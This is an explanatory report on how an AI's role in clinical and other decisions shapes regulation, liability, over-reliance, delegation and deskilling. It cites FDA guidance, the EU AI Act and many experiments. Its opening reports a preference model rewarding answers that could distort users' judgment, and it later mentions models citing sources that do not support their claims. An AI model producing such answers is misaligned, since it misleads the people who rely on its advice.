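Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training to teach an assistant which are better. Its developers had trained it to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential to distort a user's judgment. The conversations in the study took place before Anthropic published the constitution, so they cannot show whether the document has changed how Claude gives advice.

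## How law and liability depend on the AI's role

The law may treat the same model as a different product depending on whether it recommends an antibiotic, lists three of them or sends an order to the pharmacy. Regulation determines what a developer has to show before selling a system, and liability determines who pays when a patient is harmed. Both depend partly on the AI's role, but lawmakers do not always classify roles the way researchers do.

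### When software counts as a medical device

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding document on how the agency reads the law, gives examples of software that fails each condition.

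| Condition | What it requires | Software that fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image |
| Information | Displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Builds a 3D model from a CT scan to plan surgery |
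| Recommendations | Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to use at home |
| Independent review | Lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on it | Ranks depression treatments without showing the full studies behind the ranking |

Software that analyzes medical images is legally a medical device whatever its role, so an AI that sorts mammograms is regulated no more lightly than one that marks suspected cancers. Role matters mainly for software that works from the patient's record.

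### One answer or a list

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) interpreted the condition on recommendations narrowly. Software could offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but offering a single specific diagnosis or treatment made it a device. The FDA's reason was automation bias. It expected people to accept a single output more readily than a list, without considering other information.

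Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device function. The exemption therefore did not depend on whether support was descriptive or prescriptive, since a ranked list of drugs could be exempt but an output such as "Stroke risk: 12%" could not.

The agency revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, and made a small correction on January 29.

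| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single recommendation | A device function | Still a device function, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| A risk score for a specific disease | A device function | Some scores receive the same leniency |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the condition on recommendations | Fail the condition on independent review |
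| Automation bias | More likely with a single output than with a list, and under time pressure | More likely under time pressure; the FDA dropped the comparison with a list |

Under its new policy of "enforcement discretion", the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some software. One example is software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the software also analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the rules would apply. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the rules for software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

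Neither example shows how a developer would know that only one option is appropriate. Several antibiotics are often reasonable, and a risk estimate isn't an option. The FDA comes closest to a test in an example about diagnostic software, which may show a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", but it doesn't say how improbable. A developer might use the model's own confidence, but then the model's most overconfident mistakes would also count as cases with only one appropriate option.

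### The dispute over single recommendations

The FDA's old policy seemed to require a list of options in every case, even when only one made clinical sense, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Critics said the policy made developers "engineer artificial choice", according to Danzis and Dworkin's *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (2026).

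Research on sepsis treatment supports the critics. When Sivaraman and colleagues gave physicians a list of options, listing a poor option made physicians more likely to choose it, by about as much as listing a good one did. A developer who adds two inferior drugs to satisfy a regulator could therefore lead some doctors to prescribe them. The experiment also found no evidence that lists led to better decisions than single recommendations.

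Scott Gottlieb, who headed the FDA from 2017 to 2019, made a broader objection in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). He warned that companies would leave useful AI features out of electronic records to avoid device regulation. He attributed the disappointing result of the ChatGPT trial by Goh and colleagues partly to physicians having to use the chatbot outside the patient record. That is plausible, but the trial did not compare a separate chatbot with one built into the record.

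The main argument against the change is about who decides whether a single option is appropriate. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge this. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a commentary for clinicians, argues that the decision falls to developers, whose commercial interests favor a generous interpretation. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has often been too strict with low-risk software, but they worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them.

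That worry would remain even if lists did nothing to reduce automation bias. Device review can reveal that a model gives bad advice, and developers who benefit from the new policy avoid that review. But even before the policy, software that listed three antibiotics could avoid review, and a list of poor antibiotic choices can also harm a patient. The strongest reason to review a system is the damage its errors could do, and the number of options it offers is a poor measure of that damage.

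The policy may also be temporary. The FDA made the change without asking for public comment and did not alter its reading of the law, so a later administration could start enforcing the rules again. Danzis and Dworkin advise companies to consider this before building long-term products around the exception.

### Urgent decisions and independent review

The new policy would do little for a doctor deciding whether to treat sepsis. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. Its list of devices includes software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a professional. Software that recommends starting antibiotics at once would probably be a device too, as would software that lists evidence for the same urgent decision, because urgency matters more than the software's role in such cases.

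The FDA has not set a threshold for urgency, although its cardiovascular example suggests that predictions for the next 24 hours are too urgent. The January 29 correction removed leftover references to urgency from the discussion of recommendations, but in several examples urgent software still fails both the condition on recommendations and the one on independent review.

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. Newer evidence partly supports the agency. In the tumor-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists working under a countdown did not adopt harmful advice more often, but when they did adopt it, their errors were larger.

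*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that language models cannot meet the condition of independent review, because a model's explanation is another output rather than a record of how it reached its answer. A model can also cite a real article that doesn't support its claim, which a doctor would discover only by reading the article.

This argument relies on a stricter standard than the FDA recommends. The agency asks for a plain-language summary of the method, a description of the data and validation results, and relevant facts about the patient, including which ones are missing. A doctor can check a recommended drug against a guideline without knowing how the model produced the recommendation. It is uncertain whether this information would be enough for a chatbot, because the FDA's guidance does not deal directly with generative AI.

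The condition also concerns what software allows people to check, whether or not they check it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants were less likely to open all the source documents when the AI also gave an explanation. A developer could meet the legal condition with a thorough explanation that makes doctors less likely to read the evidence. The FDA now advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader, which may help.

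### Europe's duty to keep people aware

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and many medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk AI system to understand its limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on that output, and override or stop the system. The article mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations", so a risk score isn't exempt just because it is descriptive. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions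 for police and border control.

Knowing about over-reliance does not prevent it. The warnings Vicente and Matute tested reduced the harm from bad AI advice but did not eliminate it, so a developer who meets the duty with a warning would probably help users only somewhat.

Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty about automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. Article 14 places it only on the developer, but over-reliance depends partly on the organization that uses the system. For example, a doctor can over-rely on a carefully designed system if the hospital allows only two minutes per case. The Act does require organizations to assign competent people to oversight.

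Enforcement will also be difficult. To show that an overseer relied too much on an AI, a regulator needs to know what the right decision would have been, and in hiring there may be no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people use AI, so that developers have more guidance than the word "aware".

The AI's role can also determine whether Article 14 applies. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system in a listed area such as hiring is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, and notes that developers themselves assess whether their systems qualify. Software that puts job applications into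 a standard format might therefore be exempt, but not software that recommends whom to interview.

A system that only selects information is harder to classify because its selection can still influence the decision. In the think-aloud study of sepsis treatment, the mere mention of diuretics led physicians to consider them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that EU medical device law uses the developer's intended purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives it, although the software's actual influence depends on how people behave.

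These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

A doctor may pay more attention to who will take the blame than to a general duty of awareness. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this in an online experiment that randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups. The analysis included the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

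Each physician diagnosed ten written cases based on questions from China's medical licensing exam. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis, read one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its reasons, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed. Three groups also read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and saw reminders during the cases. One statement made the physician fully responsible, and another split responsibility equally. In the third version, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", disagreement between the physician and the AI triggered reminders of accountability.

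| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians in the dynamic group were significantly more accurate than those who read no statement (p = 0.004). Full responsibility made no significant difference. Equal responsibility significantly widened the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, but its apparent effect on accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

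Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally made physicians less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups, which complicates this explanation. The dynamic group must have been better at choosing which answers to change, or the AI's advice helped it more by chance. With 24 people per group and ten cases each, chance could matter a good deal.

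The dynamic version may also have worked for reasons largely unrelated to responsibility. A reminder that appears when the doctor and the AI disagree prompts her to think again at a useful moment, much like cognitive forcing. Including a group that received a neutral prompt to recheck the case at the same moment would have separated the two effects. Liu and Wu caution that doctors might come to ignore such reminders, as they do with alerts.

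No physician in the experiment could be sued, but the result for full responsibility is still relevant to policy. Telling doctors they are responsible for every mistake is the simplest rule a hospital could adopt, and it did not make these physicians better at using the AI.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who override an AI

When a patient is harmed, a US jury may have to decide whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. Either side can use the AI's advice as evidence. Kentucky's recommendations may have shielded judges from blame for lenient decisions, and an AI's agreement might protect a doctor in the same way.

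Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how AI advice affects judgments of physician liability in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). About 2,000 US adults each read a story in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not similarly improve participants' judgments of the physician.

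The first result does not show how much of the benefit came from the AI, because a physician who rejected standard advice also gave nonstandard care. The second result is more informative because standard care offered no clear advantage when an AI had recommended something else, even though physicians might expect it to be a safe choice.

In a later experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that an AI had found the problem, and others that the AI had missed it too. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% when it had missed it. In the lung cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist in the brain bleed case.

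An AI's warning can count against a doctor even if she had good reason to ignore it. If most alerts are false, she will usually be right to dismiss one, but a jury sees only the case in which she was wrong. Evidence of how often the AI raises false alarms gives jurors a fairer picture. Without it, fear of a lawsuit could push doctors to follow bad recommendations or order needless tests.

These participants read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The AI in both experiments also gave a specific answer that the doctor could follow or override. Jurors might find it harder to blame a doctor for ignoring one item in a list of evidence for and against each diagnosis, but neither experiment tested that.

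### Preparing an action and carrying it out

Newer systems do more than advise. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy, based mainly on which actions an AI may carry out and whether a person must authorize them for each patient. The sepsis examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | What the AI does | Sepsis example |
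| --- | --- | --- |
| A0: informational support | Supplies information | Displays the latest lactate result |
| A1: advisory decision support | Advises on a decision | Recommends antibiotics |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action for a person to authorize | Fills in the antibiotic order for the doctor to sign |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval for each case | Orders a repeat lactate test whenever the first is high |
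| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts it over time | Adjusts fluids and drugs as the patient's condition changes |

Liu and Liu draw an important boundary between A1 and A2, where the AI begins to prepare actions that software can execute. The doctor still decides, but instead of having to write the order herself if she agrees with the AI's advice, she can approve a prepared order with one click, and it is disagreeing that takes work. Liu and Liu therefore require her authorization to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

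At the other boundary, between A2 and A3, the AI starts acting without a person approving each case. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) similarly distinguishes drafting orders from placing them. It argues that human oversight is most useful before an irreversible or high-consequence action, not as a nominal check at the end.

In January 2026, Utah began testing a system beyond this boundary in a pilot with the company Doctronic for autonomous prescription refills. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, describe the oversight of such systems as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the AI works independently while people monitor it and take over difficult cases. They compare the human monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student arrives at the office. Like learning to defer, this arrangement depends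 on the AI recognizing its limits.

Delegation also affects who might be liable. At A3, no doctor has followed or overridden advice about the individual patient, so a plaintiff would probably have to sue the developer or whoever allowed the AI to act and set its limits. Calling the system an "employee" might lead people to shift some of the blame, as it did with some managers, but it would not give a court anyone new to hold liable.

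Liu and Liu propose that hospitals record what each AI may do and under which conditions, and suspend its authority when those conditions no longer hold. Each level applies to a specific task and action within a workflow, so one product could be A1 for antibiotics and A3 for repeat blood tests. They consider A1 or A2 appropriate for some tasks indefinitely, and do not treat the higher levels as a goal. The scale is only a proposal, and researchers still have to test whether different assessors would give the same system the same level.

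## Which role suits which decision

Rules about what an AI may do don't determine which role it should have in a particular kind of decision. In experiments that compared a recommender with an analyzer, people using the recommender generally followed more bad advice but missed fewer correct answers. The design that leads to fewer mistakes overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right.

### A break-even accuracy

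Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *o* the over-reliance with a given role and *u* the under-reliance. The person's error rate is

error rate = (1 − a) × o + a × u

Let R stand for the recommender and A for the analyzer. If the recommender has higher over-reliance and the analyzer has higher under-reliance, the recommender leads to fewer errors when

a ÷ (1 − a) > (o_R − o_A) ÷ (u_A − u_R)

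The left side is how many times the AI is right for each time it is wrong. The right side is the recommender's harm per case with bad advice, divided by its benefit per case with good advice.

Suppose that over-reliance is 0.60 with the recommender and 0.35 with the analyzer, and that under-reliance is 0.05 with the recommender and 0.12 with the analyzer. These figures are hypothetical. The right side is then 0.25 ÷ 0.07, or about 3.6, so the break-even accuracy is about 78%.

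| AI's accuracy | Error rate with the recommender | Error rate with the analyzer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 24.3% | 20.1% |
| 78% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 14.3% |

The news-sorting experiment roughly fits this pattern, since the recommender did best with the 90% accurate model but not with the 65% accurate one. The break-even point calculated from the house-price experiment's rates is roughly 76%, though that experiment used a narrower measure of over-reliance than the one used here.

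The break-even is sensitive to small errors in the rates. If the analyzer's under-reliance were 0.09 instead of 0.12, the break-even would rise from 78% to 86%. A hospital would therefore need to measure the rates with its own doctors, using many cases.

### Why the rates change

The calculation also counts every error equally. Suppose the AI's mistakes are mostly missed cases of sepsis, so that an error on a case with bad advice does three times as much harm as an error on a case with good advice. The AI then has to be right about 10.7 times as often as it is wrong, an accuracy of about 91%.

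Over-reliance and under-reliance also depend on how accurate people think the AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were much more likely to hand a decision to an AI when they believed it would be correct. If a hospital replaces its model and announces that the new one is more accurate, doctors will probably accept more of its advice, both good and bad, so the old rates of over-reliance and under-reliance would no longer apply. Experience matters too, since the more experienced pathologists in the tumor-cell experiment relied on the AI less.

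Time pressure can affect one design more than another. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less suitable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien. The scores in the table give half credit for the less suitable medicine.

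| | No AI | AI answers first | AI answers second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance, no timer | – | 41% | 36% |
| Over-reliance, timer | – | 59% | 44% |
| Score, no timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Score, timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per alien, no timer | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per alien, timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |

With the timer, people who saw the AI's answer first followed significantly more bad advice than those who answered before seeing it, but their scores were not significantly different. They were also fast enough to treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with 22 for those who answered first. Showing the advice first may therefore be better when many patients are waiting, if the AI's errors are not especially dangerous.

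In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off. People who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was removed. If doctors do the same, habits from a busy shift could affect how they use AI on a quiet one. But the puzzles gave participants all the information they needed, whereas doctors also have to draw on their training and decide what information to look for.

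### Changing the support from case to case

A system can change its role from case to case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose among four kinds of support: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation. Participants decided which of two exercise plans suited a fictitious person. The researchers trained the program on data from 142 people given the four kinds of support at random, then tested it in experiments with 316 and 964 people.

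In both experiments, people made more correct decisions with this program than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups also did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people without it. In the second, people who enjoyed such thinking less were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

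These results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The program improved accuracy largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong, and the researchers had marked those cases for it. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a hospital that knew when its AI was wrong could correct the errors.

A real system can use the AI's confidence instead. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did this for fact-checking. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability *x* that each statement was true, and adjusted the estimates to match how often such statements really were true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of correct answers from people who have seen the estimate. By the same logic as learning to defer, a person should decide when

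V(x) > the larger of x and 1 − x

In the first stage, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements, with web searches allowed. They did better than the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time. When the AI was more confident, they would have done better by following it. The researchers then tested five designs with 2,000 other people.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
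| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| The AI, for every statement | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, with its estimate | 74.9% |

The best designs divided the statements between people and the AI. Once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference, probably because an estimate near 50% gives a person little information. When people had to decide every statement, the estimates helped, and three rough values worked as well as exact percentages.

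People rejected good advice mainly because they were too sure of their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study of radiologists, however, Agarwal, Moehring and others found that distrust of the AI was the main problem. A hospital therefore can't assume that V(x) for lay people also applies to its doctors.

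The support could also vary with the person. In the alien experiment, people who tended to over-rely on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when the AI answered first and 70% when it answered second. People who relied on it less did about equally well with either order and were faster with the AI first. The system could identify the two groups fairly well from their earlier answers. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody in the experiment used a system that adapted to each person.

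Adaptive support may also change how people respond to the advice they still receive. Without a timer, people who saw the AI's answer first on only some puzzles followed more of its bad advice on those puzzles than people who saw it first on every puzzle. If a hospital shows only recommendations the AI is confident in, doctors may trust them more. That would help when the confidence is justified, but make confident errors harder to catch.

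### When people choose to delegate

In many workplaces, people decide how much to hand over to the AI. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) observed such choices among 23 experienced players in trivia tournaments. In one part of the game, a team's AI could answer by itself, and a wrong answer lost the team points. The team could prevent this by muting the AI, which then stayed muted for the rest of the game.

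The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting, but only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, when the team might already have lost points because of the AI, and 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions. Judging an AI by its recent results is sensible, but when each mistake does serious harm, waiting for a clear pattern can allow too much harm.

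Delegating a long task also makes it harder to notice that something has gone wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a substitute measure. When given the whole task at once, the agent tended to create this measure from the same variables it then used for prediction. The resulting model looked more than 90% accurate, but its predictions were useless. Eleven of the 20 submissions had this flaw.

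Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Those with more data science expertise more often divided the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and checked the agent's work, which left them less time to finish. The study had only 20 participants, so it is more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them, but it shows why an organization should not judge an agent by how much finished work it produces.

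People's stated willingness to delegate is also a poor guide to what they do. Among participants, it was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. This is a problem for the wider research because, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), most studies of everyday delegation measure intentions or self-reported use instead of observed reliance.

### When the AI is more accurate than the person

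An advisory role is hardest to justify when the AI is more accurate than the person who reviews it. An AI deciding alone gives the same results as a recommender that people always follow, with over-reliance of 1 and under-reliance of 0. The table applies the recommender's illustrative rates from above to 1,000 cases, with the reviewer catching 40% of the AI's errors and rejecting 5% of its correct answers.

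| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 50 | 56 |

With these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the AI is more than about 89% accurate. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that she could wrongly overrule. She may learn to overrule a very accurate AI less often, but she will probably also catch fewer of its errors. If she always agrees with it, her review delays the decision without changing it.

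Two studies support the argument made with invented rates. In the nephrology trial, clinicians with GPT-5's suggestions were about 20 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5 alone. Agarwal and colleagues also predicted how their fact-checking designs would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026 that could search the web. The model alone would be 86.4% accurate, compared with 83.0% if people made every decision with its estimates and 86.7% under the best division of the work, in which people would decide 13.9% of the statements. Having people make every decision would therefore add about 34 errors per 1,000 statements compared with using the model alone.

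That prediction assumes people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. It also concerns lay people checking statements based on Wikipedia, not professionals. Still, the best mix was so close to full automation that human review needs a justification other than average accuracy.

Rare but severe failures are one reason to keep a reviewer. At 99% accuracy in the table, she corrects 4 errors and adds about 50, so review reduces total harm only if an error she corrects is more than 12 times as harmful as one she adds. That could be true if the AI occasionally prescribes ten times the safe dose. But research on mammography suggests that people are bad at spotting problems they almost never see. A separate check for dangerous doses would address that risk without asking a doctor to reconsider every prescription.

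A person may also know something the AI doesn't, such as a symptom that a patient mentions but nobody has entered in the record. In the part of the trivia game where teams saw their two AIs' answers before deciding, their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AIs' answers would have reached only 77.6%. The question writers had targeted the different weaknesses of people and AI, so the teams' advantage over the AIs may be smaller elsewhere. But when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

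Giving the missing information to the AI may be more effective. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in fact-checking rose from about 80% to 86.4% when it could search the web. In the original experiment, people could search but GPT-4o could not. Even so, a formula that combined their judgments with GPT-4o's was right only 75.3% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% from dividing up the statements. A doctor's knowledge of her patient is a stronger reason for review if it is hard to put into words or comes from an examination that only she can do.

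Accountability can be a reason to keep a human reviewer even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the US, respondents' written answers showed a preference for letting AI do substantial parts of a task while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. A patient may reasonably want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. But delegation can shift accountability and influence how ethically people behave, according to research that Park and colleagues cite. And a doctor who approves decisions she can't evaluate takes the blame without real control. For such decisions, it may be better to hold someone responsible for setting the AI's limits and auditing its results.

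### Loss of skill

People who rely on an AI may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some clinics use AI to mark possible growths on the video. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centers introduced such a system.

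In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance had declined.

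However, the study did not randomize anyone, so a change in the patients, the season or something else about the clinics' work could have caused part of the decline. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, which might be easier to reverse.

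Other studies suggest the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal". In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study compared only six doctors. AI might help beginners learn what to look for while making experienced doctors less attentive.

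Loss of skill matters most when doctors have to work without the AI or catch its mistakes. Doctors who have lost skill will miss more of the AI's errors, which weakens the case for relying on human review. If an AI is reliably better than doctors and always available, some loss of skill may be acceptable, as long as enough people can still check the AI and take over when it fails.

Designing support that preserves skill is harder than designing support that improves accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues trained versions of their program to maximize

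(1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without AI

where λ is the weight on learning. With λ = 1, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less learned more than they did with the accuracy version in the first experiment, but the larger one found no significant difference. In the larger experiment, members of this group also learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, but they followed more bad advice. Explanations without recommendations may therefore be more suitable for practice cases, where a doctor's mistakes harm nobody.
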